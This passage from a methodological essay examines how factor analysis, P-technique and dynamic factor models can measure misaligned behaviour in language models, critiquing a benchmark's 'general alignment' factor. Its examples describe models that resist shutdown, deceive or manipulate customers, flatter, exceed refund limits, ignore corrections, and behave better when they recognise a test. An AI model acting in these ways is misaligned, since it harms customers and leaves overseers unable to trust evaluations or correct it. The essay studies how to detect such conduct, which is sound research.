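Self-preservation is the only behaviour with a negative loading, −0.113. Unless Petrova and Burden reversed the self-preservation scores before the analysis, which they do not mention, this means that models with a high general score were slightly more self-preserving. In their scoring rubric, a high score means less self-preservation, just as high scores for the other faults mean less of those faults. In the rubric's example, a user asks whether the model would want its kill switch removed. A model that clearly supports keeping the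 switch gets a 5, and one that argues against human oversight gets a 1. Petrova and Burden instead take the negative loading to mean that models with a high general score "show reduced self-preserving behaviour".

The relationship is very weak, with the component accounting for only 1.3 per cent of the variance in self-preservation (the square of the loading). With only 24 models, chance could easily produce a loading of this size, and Petrova and Burden call for replication in a larger sample.

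They also suggest that self-preservation may need targeted work because general alignment training might not improve it. The weak loading is consistent with this whichever direction the scores are coded in, but it doesn't show what training would do. It does mean that a model's general score gives almost no information about how the model responds to the prospect of being shut down.

### Whether training on one behaviour improves the others

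Petrova and Burden suggest practical uses for the general component. Evaluators might test a few well-chosen behaviours instead of all 37, and might use a model's general score to predict how it will do on untested behaviours. These uses require only that the correlations hold for new models from the same population.

Their suggestion that training on one property "may transfer to others" is a much stronger claim, because it concerns what happens when a developer changes a model. They acknowledge in their limitations section that the correlations could be an artefact of developers applying similar training across objectives, as in the earlier case of developers who train against both of two faults or against neither. The table of 24 models would look the same whether the correlation of 0.87 came entirely from transfer or entirely from developers training against each behaviour separately.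 In the first case, improving a model by one standard deviation on deception might improve it by as much as 0.87 standard deviations on coercive persuasion, while in the second it would not improve it on coercive persuasion at all.

The published scores suggest that a model's overall score depends heavily on its developer. Anthropic's three models rank first, second and fourth overall, and Mistral's three models take the last three places. Differences between developers account for about 85 per cent of the variance in overall scores, compared with the 35 per cent expected by chance with 24 models from nine developers. This pattern could arise if developers trained each behaviour separately, if some developers had found a single method that improves many behaviours, or if some had built more capable models.

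Petrova and Burden checked capability by comparing the general score with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. In the 19 models that had both, the correlation was 0.72, so the two share about 52 per cent of their variance. If capability is related to each behaviour only through the general factor, we can estimate what would remain after controlling for it. Two typical behaviours that correlate at 0.54 would each correlate with capability at about 0.53, and their correlation among equally capable models would be

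(0.54 − 0.53²) / (1 − 0.53²) ≈ 0.36

Capability could account for a good part of the general factor, but probably not all of it. The factor may correlate with capability because more capable models understand better what a scenario requires, or because the developers with the most money spend more on both capability and alignment.

### Factors in ability

Researchers applied factor analysis to the abilities of language models before they applied it to alignment. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together these explained 82 per cent of the variance, although the factor model fitted the data poorly. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one general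 factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance in 591 models.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75 per cent of the variance, with every loading above 0.76.

One explanation for such a factor is that larger models do better on almost everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this with 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that the number of parameters (weights) could predict. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for scale. That seems too strong, since three quarters of the average correlation remained. However, the number of parameters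 is an incomplete measure of scale because it leaves out the amount of training data.

A deployed model has the same number of parameters in every conversation, so differences in size can't make its scores on two tasks rise and fall together. If size accounts for part of a factor found across models, that part won't appear within a single model.

The same is true of other fixed features of a model's development. Burnell and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor and −0.50 with the language-modelling factor. Instruction tuning may therefore partly explain why these factors are separate. A sample of only instruction-tuned models might have a different factor structure.

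### Changes between generations of models

Krakauer studied how the general factor changes over time. His table covered 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but more than half of its cells were empty, so his main analysis used the 19 models with scores on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and advanced science. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, partly because newer models do better on all five benchmarks. After he removed each benchmark's linear trend over release dates, the first component accounted for 77 per cent.

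Krakauer then compared models of similar age on the same five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77 per cent among seven released between April and September 2024. He attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers adopted different architectures and trained some models specifically for coding.

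That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. He found a general component in each group when he tested for one, but did not test whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The average benchmark score also rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two periods. The later models may have been close to the maximum on some benchmarks, which would weaken the correlations even without specialisation. After September 2024 a second factor seems to appear, separating mathematical and scientific reasoning from general knowledge and simpler tasks. This factor is based on four models, and he says he cannot confirm it statistically.

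Krakauer also subtracted the general component from the scores of all 19 models and correlated the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the mean of all ten was −0.24. He interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, for example between knowledge and coding. But the arithmetic would produce a similar result without any trade-offs. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component, so each model's five remainders add up to nearly zero. When five such remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation is about −1/4.

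Even so, the effect of controlling for release date shows that the strength of a general factor depends on which generations of models are in the sample. Petrova and Burden included both older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and newer ones, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. If developers got better at preventing many kinds of misconduct over that period, a general alignment factor would appear partly because the models' release dates differ. Petrova and Burden did not control for such a trend, although they propose tracking successive releases in future work.

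### Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items

A general factor can also come from how models respond to a test's format. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, studied this with questionnaires and choice tasks designed for people. They distinguished a trait, such as neuroticism, from a response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale or one labelled option regardless of the question.

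To separate the two, a questionnaire needs items that point in opposite directions. Agreeing with "I worry about things" indicates high neuroticism, so the item is forward-keyed. Agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates low neuroticism, so the item is reverse-keyed. Meyer and colleagues write the answer of respondent i to item j as

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ and bᵢ are respondent i's trait and response bias, and εᵢⱼ is random error. The key kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A strong trait raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, whereas a positive bias raises both.

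Take two models that answer on a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3:

| | Trait | Bias | Forward-keyed answers | Reverse-keyed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Model B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Forward-keyed items alone would make the two models look equally neurotic. The reverse-keyed items show that only model A is more neurotic than the midpoint, while model B tends to choose high numbers. Subtracting a model's reverse-keyed average from its forward-keyed average and halving the result gives its trait relative to the midpoint, which is 1 for model A and 0 for model B. The mean of the two averages, minus the midpoint, gives the model's bias.

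The same idea gives a test for a whole sample. If traits and biases are independent, the covariance across respondents between the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages is

cov(forward, reverse) = variance of the biases − variance of the traits

Respondents therefore differ mostly in the trait if the correlation, ρ, is negative and mostly in bias if it is positive. With enough items to make random error negligible, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance.

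Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item questionnaire on the Big Five traits to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 across people and +0.68 across models, so bias accounted for 9 per cent of the variance in people and 84 per cent in models. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the variance in people and 81 to 90 per cent in models. Five of the models gave the same answer to every item. Without them, the correlations across models were still between 0.55 and 0.74, which implies that bias accounts for at least 77 per cent of the variance.

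The researchers also found the problem beyond personality questionnaires, using 24 scales and tasks about risk, including choices between lotteries in which the risky option could be labelled A or B. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 across models, which would normally suggest that the items measure the same trait. On balanced instruments it fell to about zero. Over all 29 instruments, the correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation between items was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. The pattern for models also held when the researchers showed them the earlier items or reversed the order of the answer options.

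These results show that many personality profiles of language models are unreliable, but they don't show that models have no stable dispositions. The percentages are shares of the differences between models, so they would also be high if the models had very similar traits. Meyer and colleagues accept that better instruments might find stable dispositions. They also found less bias in proprietary models (0.23 on average) than in open-weight ones (0.48), but still more than in people (0.09).

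### What response bias implies for a factor

If the same bias affects several questionnaires, it creates correlations between traits that have nothing to do with one another. Suppose that two traits are unrelated across models, that 85 per cent of the variance in answers comes from a bias shared by both questionnaires, and that the questionnaires are long enough for random error to be negligible. The correlation between the models' scores then depends entirely on the keying:

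| Items used | Correlation between the two trait scores |
|---|---|
| Both questionnaires forward-keyed | 0.85 |
| One forward-keyed, the other reverse-keyed | −0.85 |
| Both balanced | 0 |

An analyst could therefore find a general factor, a conflict between the two traits, or no relationship at all, depending on which items the questionnaires included. Adding more models would not help, because the models differ in this bias in a real and repeatable way.

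The bias may not vary within a model. Meyer and colleagues' equation gives each model one fixed bias. If that is right, the bias adds the same amount to a model's answers on every occasion, so it contributes nothing to the covariance within the model. A factor that comes entirely from bias would then disappear in a P-technique analysis. If the bias changed from one conversation to another, it could also produce a factor within the model.

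A tendency to choose high numbers cannot explain Petrova and Burden's general alignment factor, because a judge scored the models' conversations. A similar problem could still arise if caution is the right response in most scenarios, because a model that hesitates or declines whenever a request seems unusual would then score well on many behaviours without being especially honest. The rubric partly prevents this, because a perfect score also requires the model to be helpful.

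A stronger safeguard would be to include scenarios in which caution is the mistake, the equivalent of reverse-keyed items. For the company's customer-service model, one scenario might involve a customer who needs a plain answer about whether a faulty product is dangerous. If honest models do well on both kinds of scenario, general caution is not the explanation.

### One row per model

| Study | Rows | Columns | Result |
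|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 models | 37 behaviours | first component: 60.2 per cent of variance |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models | 27 tasks | three factors: 82 per cent together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 benchmarks | one factor: about 66 per cent |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 benchmarks | one factor: 75 per cent |
| Kearns | 4,395 models | 19 tasks | mean correlation: 0.64, or 0.48 after controlling for size |
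| Krakauer, main analysis | 19 models | 5 benchmarks | first component: 90 per cent, or 77 per cent after removing the time trend |
| Meyer and colleagues | 56 models | items from 29 instruments | bias: 81 to 90 per cent of differences on five personality traits |

None of these studies estimates within-model structure, and most could not do so with their data. P-technique needs several scores from the same occasion. In the alignment benchmark, each scenario produces a score for only one behaviour, so no conversation has a score for both deception and coercive persuasion. The capability tables contain one average for each model on each benchmark, and the mathematics and coding benchmarks use different questions. Meyer and colleagues asked each item in a new conversation and, in their main analysis, set the models to choose the most probable answer, so they have no repeated occasions on which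 a model's answers could vary together.

Researchers could get suitable data by rerunning the alignment scenarios and having the judge score every conversation on several behaviours. This would give about 900 occasions for each model, but some behaviours, such as responses to a shutdown, would come up in only a few of them.

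## P-technique: factor analysis of a single model

P-technique uses the same calculations as R-technique, but each row of the table is a different occasion on which the same model acted. An analyst can run a language model through hundreds of conversations in a day, far more occasions than most studies of people collect from one person. It is harder to find occasions on which several behaviours can vary, and to score every behaviour on each occasion.

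### Why an ordinary benchmark table cannot be used

Petrova and Burden's benchmark scores each scenario on only one behaviour. A table of one model's results, with a row for each of the 904 scenarios and a column for each of the 37 behaviours, would have scores in only 904 of its 33,448 cells. We can't calculate the covariance between any two behaviours because no scenario is scored on both.

This gap does not affect comparisons between models, because every model has an average for deception and an average for manipulation. A single model has only one such pair of averages, which is too few to compute a correlation. Pairing its deception and manipulation scenarios in order, first with first and second with second, would not help. The order is arbitrary, and random pairing gives a correlation near zero however closely the two behaviours go together within conversations.

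Questionnaires have the same gap when researchers send each item separately. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compares 50 models on 45 questionnaires, with one item per request and a temperature of 1 (a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word). If a researcher repeated this with one model, its answers would vary only through that randomness. Because the requests are independent, the variation in one answer would be uncorrelated with the variation in another.

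A judge could fill the empty cells by rescoring the existing transcripts on every behaviour, but differences in conversation length could then distort the results. In some scenarios, a follow-up message that increases the pressure appears only if the model has already shown some weakness. Conversations where the model slipped are therefore longer and contain more chances for every other fault, which could by itself produce positive correlations. A single-model study needs scripts whose length does not depend on what the model does.

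### A task with room for every behaviour

The basic requirement is co-scoring: every occasion must give the model a real chance to show or avoid each behaviour, and a judge must score all the behaviours on that same occasion. For the company with the customer-service model, an occasion could be a twelve-message conversation about a faulty heater:

| Behaviour | What creates the opportunity | What the judge scores |
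|---|---|---|
| Deception | the manual mentions a known fault | misleading the customer about the fault |
| Manipulation | the model has a sales target for repair cover | using false urgency or fear to sell it |
| Flattery | the customer describes a clumsy repair attempt | praise that the attempt does not deserve |
| Overreach | the refund tool accepts sums above the authorised limit | exceeding the limit |
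| Ignoring corrections | a supervisor changes an instruction halfway through | carrying on as before |

The analyst then varies the strength of each pressure from one situation to the next. The fault can be trivial or dangerous, and the sales target can be easy or nearly out of reach. Ideally, the analyst sets each pressure independently and at random. If all five pressures are strong in some situations and all five are weak in others, the behaviours will rise and fall together simply because the pressures do.

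The pressures in real customers' problems aren't independent, though. A company that only wants to predict which conversations will go wrong should therefore sample situations from its own records. The independent design is more useful for finding out whether the behaviours are connected inside the model.

### The procedure

1. Fix the weights, system prompt, tools and sampling settings, and start every conversation without any memory of earlier ones.
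2. Define the population of situations and draw a random sample from it.
3. Run the model in each situation and score every behaviour on the same transcript.
4. Remove any behaviour that has the same score in every situation.
5. Choose the number of factors by parallel analysis.
6. Estimate the loadings and rotate the factors.
7. Repeat the analysis on fresh situations.

Step 4 is necessary because calculating a correlation involves dividing by the standard deviation, which is zero for a behaviour that never varies. Removing a behaviour also narrows the conclusion, because if the model never exceeded its refund limit, the analysis cannot show how overreach relates to anything else. Very rare behaviours are nearly as uninformative. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) codes 6,275 responses from frontier models for motifs such as shame and fear of evaluation. It leaves out one motif that occurred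 in only 0.1 per cent of them, or about six responses.

Parallel analysis decides how many factors to keep by comparing the data with random data of the same size. The analyst first computes an eigenvalue for each possible factor, which measures how much variance the factor captures, with each behaviour contributing 1 to the total. The analyst then shuffles each column separately, which keeps every behaviour's distribution but destroys the relations between behaviours, and recomputes the eigenvalues. After repeating this several hundred times, the analyst keeps the factors whose real eigenvalues exceed 95 per cent of the shuffled ones. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, three factors passed this test and the fourth missed by 0.01. For three of the 29 people whom Strohacker and colleagues analysed, the software could not extract as many factors as parallel analysis had indicated, so the researchers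 extracted one fewer.

For step 6, *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) recommends principal axis factoring, which, unlike principal component analysis, analyses only the variance that the behaviours share. An oblique rotation allows the factors to correlate, which is sensible when there is no reason to expect the dispositions to be unrelated.

For step 7, analysts commonly compare two sets of loadings, a and b, with Tucker's congruence coefficient:

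φ = Σaⱼbⱼ / √(Σaⱼ² × Σbⱼ²)

The coefficient equals 1 when the loadings are proportional. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* treats 0.95 or more as equivalence, and compares runs 1 to 15 of a questionnaire with runs 16 to 30. This comparison shows that the loadings are not an accident of random sampling, but both halves use the same questions. A P-technique study also needs new situations, since a factor may depend on a few unusual ones. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of model-generated survey answers, adds that the coefficient is too high when the analyst searches for the best match between two sets of factors, and recommends using shuffled data to correct it.

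### Five behaviours in 300 situations

In this invented example, the company runs its model once in each of 300 heater situations, and a judge scores the five faults from 0 (absent) to 10 (severe). The correlations across situations are:

| | Deception | Manipulation | Flattery | Overreach | Ignoring corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Manipulation | | 1 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
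| Flattery | | | 1 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Overreach | | | | 1 | 0.40 |
| Ignoring corrections | | | | | 1 |

Parallel analysis supports two factors. The first three eigenvalues are 2.09, 1.29 and 0.60. In random data with 300 rows and five columns, the first eigenvalue exceeds about 1.2, and the second about 1.1, only 5% of the time. A single factor does not fit the correlations, although all ten are positive. It would require the product 0.56 × 0.40 = 0.224 to equal 0.16 × 0.09 = 0.014, and the difference is far too large to be chance.

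The table suggests which behaviours belong together: deception, manipulation and flattery on one factor, and overreach and ignoring corrections on the other. The loadings on the first factor follow from the three correlations among its behaviours, as in the earlier three-behaviour example:

deception: √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = √0.64 = 0.8

manipulation: 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7

flattery: 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6

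The second factor has only two behaviours, so their correlation of 0.40 gives the product of the loadings but not the loadings themselves. Deception's correlations with these two behaviours supply the missing information. If deception is related to them only because the two factors correlate, the ratio 0.16 / 0.10 = 1.6 is also the ratio of their loadings. Then

overreach: √(0.40 × 1.6) = √0.64 = 0.8

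ignoring corrections: 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5

correlation between the factors: 0.16 / (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.25

These values reproduce all ten correlations to two decimal places. A computer would use all the correlations at once, but its answer would be almost the same because the fit is this close.

| Behaviour | First factor | Second factor | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.8 | 0 | 64 per cent |
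| Manipulation | 0.7 | 0 | 49 per cent |
| Flattery | 0.6 | 0 | 36 per cent |
| Overreach | 0 | 0.8 | 64 per cent |
| Ignoring corrections | 0 | 0.5 | 25 per cent |

The data come from two weakly related factors, but an analyst who stopped at the first principal component would have reported a general tendency to misbehave. That component accounts for 42 per cent of the variance, and its loadings are all positive (0.81, 0.78, 0.73, 0.43 and 0.35).

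The loadings on the second factor are much less certain than those on the first. The ratio of 1.6 comes from two small correlations, each with a standard error of about 0.06, so sampling error alone could make it much larger or smaller. Suppose the company runs 300 fresh situations and gets these loadings:

| Behaviour | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Manipulation | 0.72 | −0.05 |
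| Flattery | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Overreach | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Ignoring corrections | 0.02 | 0.85 |

The first factor's congruence with the original is 1.442 / √(1.49 × 1.4014), or about 1.00. The second factor's is 0.785 / √(0.89 × 0.9519), or 0.85. Overreach and ignoring corrections still go together, but the study has not established how strongly each depends on the factor. Adding a third behaviour of the same kind, such as using customer records without permission, would help to establish this.

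The company can conclude that in heater conversations like these, deception is a good reason to check for manipulation. When deception is one standard deviation above the model's average, the best linear prediction for manipulation is 0.56 standard deviations above its average. For overreach it is only 0.16, so monitoring for deception would be a poor way to catch unauthorised refunds. The company should not yet call the first factor "dishonesty" or conclude that the model has a goal of misleading customers, because several other things could produce the same table.

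### Repeated runs and varied situations

Some of the correlation of 0.56 may come from differences between situations, and some from chance events within a conversation. For example, a lie that the model happens to tell in its second message may commit it to more pressure later. To separate the two, the analyst has to run each situation at least twice. The law of total covariance then applies within the model:

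covariance across single runs = covariance due to situations + average covariance between runs of the same situation

We can estimate the first part by computing the covariance, across all situations, between the deception score from one run and the manipulation score from the other run of the same situation. Chance events in the two runs are independent, so only the situation can make the scores covary. If this covariance is 0.42 when both scores have a variance of 1, situations account for 0.42 of the 0.56 and the remaining 0.14 arises within conversations.

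Adding situations is usually more useful than adding runs per situation. In a study of 600 conversations, 300 situations with two runs each are enough to separate variation between situations from random variation between runs, while six situations with 100 runs each would give precise results for only those six. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the random variation, but the study then no longer describes the model as customers use it.

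The judge's inconsistency also adds variance. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a test of how well models understand office documents, separates this variance from the model's by running each prompt three times and grading each answer three times. Differences between grades of the same answer must come from the judges, and any further differences between answers to the same prompt must come from the model.

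### Number of situations and rare faults

A correlation of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.05 when estimated from 300 situations, compared with 0.19 when estimated from 24 models. Strohacker and colleagues give 100 occasions as the usual rule of thumb for P-technique, and their own study had about four occasions per item.

These figures assume that the situations are independent. An analyst might produce 300 situations by writing 30 templates and filling each with ten different sets of names and products. If half the variance in each behaviour depends on the template, a weak correlation estimated from these 300 situations is about as precise as one estimated from 92 independent situations.

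Serious faults are also rare, so most scores may be zero. Suppose the judge records only whether each fault occurred. Deception occurs in 30 of the 300 conversations and manipulation in 6, all of which also contain deception. The correlation is still only 0.43, because two yes-or-no scores with different frequencies cannot correlate perfectly. If one of those 6 conversations had contained no deception and the totals had stayed the same, the correlation would have been 0.35. Ordinary correlations can therefore group behaviours by how common they are, and the analyst may mistake such a group for a factor.

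A common remedy is to assume a continuous tendency behind each score. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Idiographic Personality Gaussian Process for Psychological Assessment*, use a model of this kind, in which a person's rating rises each time the underlying tendency passes a threshold. Polychoric correlations use the same idea to estimate how the underlying tendencies correlate. *A Semi-Automated System for Generating Dialogue-Based TTS Lessons Using Large Language Models* (2026) combines them with a parallel analysis in which the random data have the same proportion of each rating as the real data. But these methods cannot make up for having only six manipulative conversations. It may be better to sample more situations in which manipulation is tempting, then weight them down to their real frequency.

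Chen and colleagues also show how to manage with fewer occasions, by giving each person loadings that combine a part common to everyone with a part unique to that person. They simulated 10 people, 20 items and 30 occasions, and measured the error in the estimated structure from 0 (the right structure) to 1 (an unrelated one). The error was 0.13 for the combined model, 0.26 with common loadings only and 0.53 with individual loadings only. The simulated people did have a common structure, which favours the combined model. With language models, an analyst who borrows loadings from a comparison of models has also partly assumed the agreement that the study was meant to test.

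### Errors from the judge

When one judge scores five behaviours on the same transcript, a general good or bad impression can affect all five scores. Psychologists call this the halo effect. If the true scores are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, and the impression adds the same error, with a variance of 0.25, to every score, then each pair of scores will correlate at 0.20. Grading each transcript several times and averaging will not help if the judge forms the same impression each time.

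Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured this halo effect in essay marking as the correlation that remains between a judge's subscores after a statistical model has accounted for essay quality. Asking for each subscore in a separate call reduced the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 across six of the cheaper judges. This was an exploratory test in a preprint and used essays rather than conversations, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also scores one criterion at a time for this reason. Since some halo remained, a stronger precaution is to give each behaviour to a different judge model, so that an error peculiar to one judge cannot create a correlation between two behaviours. The judges should come from different developers, because *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that judges from different model families disagree 2.17 times as much as judges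 from the same family.

The paired runs described above provide a check on halo effects that arise within a transcript. An impression that the judge forms from one transcript cannot affect its score for another, so these effects do not contribute to the covariance between runs. That covariance still includes any error that the judge repeats whenever it sees the same situation.

If a judge is always too harsh by the same amount, the covariances between scores don't change. But a judge that changes partway through can distort them by raising or lowering all five scores at once. In Sunkavalli's study, replacing a judge with a newer version moved the average mark by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that changing the rating scale alone could shift a measured bias by up to 0.93 points. The analyst should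 therefore fix the judge, its instructions and its scale before starting, and score the transcripts in random order.

### Factors that come from the situations

Even with perfect scores, a factor may reflect an uninteresting property of the situations, such as their length. Suppose the model has a 5 per cent chance of committing each fault in any message, independently of the other faults. Half the conversations have 5 messages from the model and half have 20. Then 23 per cent of the short conversations contain a given fault, compared with 64 per cent of the long ones, and any two faults correlate at 0.18 across conversations. The analyst will therefore find a general factor, even though only the length of the conversations connects the faults.

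Topic and difficulty can have the same effect. If the model knows little about gas heaters, it may invent facts, oversell and misread its instructions in every conversation about them. The analyst can record such features in advance, subtract the average score for each topic and length, and see whether the factor remains. Doing this with every feature would be a mistake. Someone studying goals wants to know whether the model behaves differently when the truth would hinder a goal than when it wouldn't, and subtracting the average score for each case would remove that difference.

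Tests that the model can recognise are harder to deal with. Suppose it detects that half the situations are tests and behaves better in them, so each fault's score averages 1 in those situations and 3 in the rest. Within each group, the scores have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. Across all the situations, every pair of faults will correlate at 0.5. In the company's service, where no customer is a test, the correlation would be zero. Petrova and Burden's benchmark measures evaluation awareness in separate scenarios, so it does not show which of the other scenarios a model recognised as tests.

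An analyst can ask a separate judge to mark any transcript in which the model mentions being tested, and repeat the analysis without those transcripts. This misses cases where the model detects the test without mentioning it. A better check is to score a sample of real conversations, with customers' consent, and compare the loadings with those from the test transcripts.

### Autocorrelation and the single case

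Psychologists have long objected that P-technique ignores the order of the occasions. Moods carry over from one occasion to the next, so successive rows are not independent, and the correlations within each occasion miss any effect that takes time to appear. Strohacker and colleagues cite two simulation studies in reply. One found that this dependence does not harm parallel analysis, and the other found that P-technique recovers factors about as well as methods that model time explicitly.

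The objection hardly applies to separate conversations with a model that has fixed weights and no memory, because one conversation cannot affect the next. It applies fully when the occasions are messages or steps in one long run, so the analyst needs dynamic factor analysis in that case.

The other standard objection is that we learn nothing about other cases by studying one. A company that wants to know about its own model can accept this limitation. Its findings also apply to every copy of the deployed model until the developer updates it.

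To researchers who want general laws, Nesselroade and Molenaar reply that such laws may concern factors rather than individual behaviours. The same underlying process can appear differently in different people. Hard manual labour, for example, tires different muscles in someone who swings a hammer and someone who hoes corn. Nesselroade and Molenaar therefore let the loadings differ between individuals and look for relations among the factors that hold for everyone. This is reasonable, but it makes it harder to show that two factors are the same. If one model's "dishonesty" consists of omissions and another's of flattery, an analyst needs evidence beyond the loadings to justify giving both factors the same name.

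### The nearest published studies

No published study appears to have applied P-technique, under that name, to a language model. The closest is probably *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024). It gave two personality questionnaires, with 102 items in all, to three GPT models about 400 times each and analysed each model separately. Each prompt contained both questionnaires, so every run had a score for every item.

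A version of GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out a factor analysis. For each of the other two models, answers to the different items on a questionnaire about dark traits, such as psychopathy, had too little in common to analyse. On the other questionnaire, the researchers found five factors for GPT-3.5 Turbo and seven for GPT-4, but most of them made no sense as personality traits. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items. A response bias that shifts from run to run would explain this, which suggests that such a bias can vary within a model as well as between models.

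Peereboom and colleagues varied the temperature at random between runs, which could itself have created a factor, but they found no sensible structure at fixed temperatures either. They conclude that these traits may not exist in language models. Their design cannot establish that, because they repeated a single prompt, and a trait that stays constant across runs produces no covariance. They acknowledge a version of this point, noting that they treated each model as a population of respondents, and that if a model is one individual, the analysis would need more variation in the trait than their data may contain.

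*Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) also analysed data generated by individual models. Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues had five models produce answers to a 44-item questionnaire on how students learn, and compared the factors with those expected in real students. Each row of data represents a simulated student, so the factors describe how the model portrays differences among students. Those differences may not resemble the variation in the model's own behaviour.

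*When AI Takes the Couch* comes closer to co-scoring real behaviour, since it codes each free-text response for every motif. However, it reports one factor analysis of responses from frontier models, so its three factors may partly reflect differences between models. Researchers could use the same coding for a P-technique study by analysing each model's responses separately.

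## Dynamic factor analysis: when earlier behaviour affects later behaviour

P-technique ignores the order of the occasions, so shuffling the rows of the table doesn't change the correlations, the loadings or the number of factors. But order matters when the rows are successive messages in one conversation. If the company's customer-service model denies a known fault in its third message, that denial is part of the input for its fourth.

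*A Dynamic Factor Model for the Analysis of Multivariate Time Series* (Molenaar, 1985) proposed dynamic factor analysis, which models how variables are related across occasions as well as on the same occasion. Cattell had already tried simpler methods, such as searching for the single delay at which each variable correlates most strongly with a factor. Molenaar objected that an effect can last for several occasions, so no single delay describes it.

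### Lagged covariance

The lagged covariance of two behaviours, x and y, compares x on one occasion with y some number of occasions earlier. At lag u it is

c(u) = average over t of [x(t) − mean of x] × [y(t − u) − mean of y]

At lag 0 this is the ordinary covariance. At lag 1 there are two covariances for each pair of behaviours, because manipulation may follow deception more often than deception follows manipulation. The definition assumes a stationary series.

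P-technique fits a factor model to the lag-0 covariances alone. Molenaar points out that this makes sense only if the covariances at all other lags are zero.

### Two models of how the past matters

In Molenaar's model, behaviour depends on both present and past values of the factor:

y(t) = Λ(0)f(t) + Λ(1)f(t−1) + … + Λ(s)f(t−s) + e(t)

Here y(t) contains the scores for all the behaviours at step t, f(t) is the factor, and e(t) contains the unique parts. Λ(0) holds the loadings on the factor's present value, Λ(1) those on its value one step earlier, and so on up to a maximum lag s. An event's effects therefore spread over several steps, and their timing can differ between behaviours. For example, a reminder about the sales target might make the company's model flatter the customer at once and manipulate them two messages later.

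Molenaar applied this model to other researchers' measurements of an 8-day-old infant's brain activity, heart rate, breathing rate and the variability of both rates, taken over 124 successive three-minute intervals. One factor with effects at lags 0, 1 and 2 described the data about as well as two factors did. The loadings for brain activity and the two measures of variability peaked after one interval, and the loadings for heart rate and breathing rate peaked after two, a sequence that P-technique could not have found. Molenaar tentatively identified the factor as arousal, which in one theory first widens the range of bodily responses and then shifts their average.

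The process factor model places the delay in the factor itself:

y(t) = Λf(t) + e(t)

f(t) = b × f(t−1) + z(t)

The second equation is an autoregression, in which a share b of the factor's value carries over from each step to the next and z(t) is a new random shock. All the behaviours respond immediately to the factor's current value. On this account, the language model has spells of, say, dishonesty, which affect all its dishonest behaviours together and then fade. If b is 0.6, 60 per cent of a shock remains after one step, 36 per cent after two and 8 per cent after five.

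The two models can describe exactly the same data. Suppose the factor has a variance of 1, b is 0.6, and the loadings are 0.8 for deception and 0.7 for manipulation. A series of unrelated shocks, each with a variance of 1 and lasting effects, can replace this persistent factor. The lagged loadings are then 0.64, 0.38, 0.23 and so on for deception, and 0.56, 0.34, 0.20 and so on for manipulation. Molenaar and Ram explain that if all the lagged loadings are left free, the analyst cannot tell from the data how the factor behaves over time. The analyst has to fix this in advance, and every choice fits equally well. A good fit of Molenaar's model therefore can't show that there is a lasting disposition, which is part of having a goal.

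The process factor model is more restrictive, so data can count against it. Molenaar and Ram simulated 400 occasions of five variables that all depended on one persistent factor, and gave just one variable an additional lagged loading of −0.5. The process factor model did not fit (its chi-square was 752, where a correct model should give about 313), while a model with lagged loadings did. But two other fit indices were 0.93, just below the usual threshold of 0.95, so a less careful analyst might have accepted the wrong model.

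### Testing for one persistent factor

With the same numbers as before, and with unique parts that are independent from step to step, the covariances for two successive steps are:

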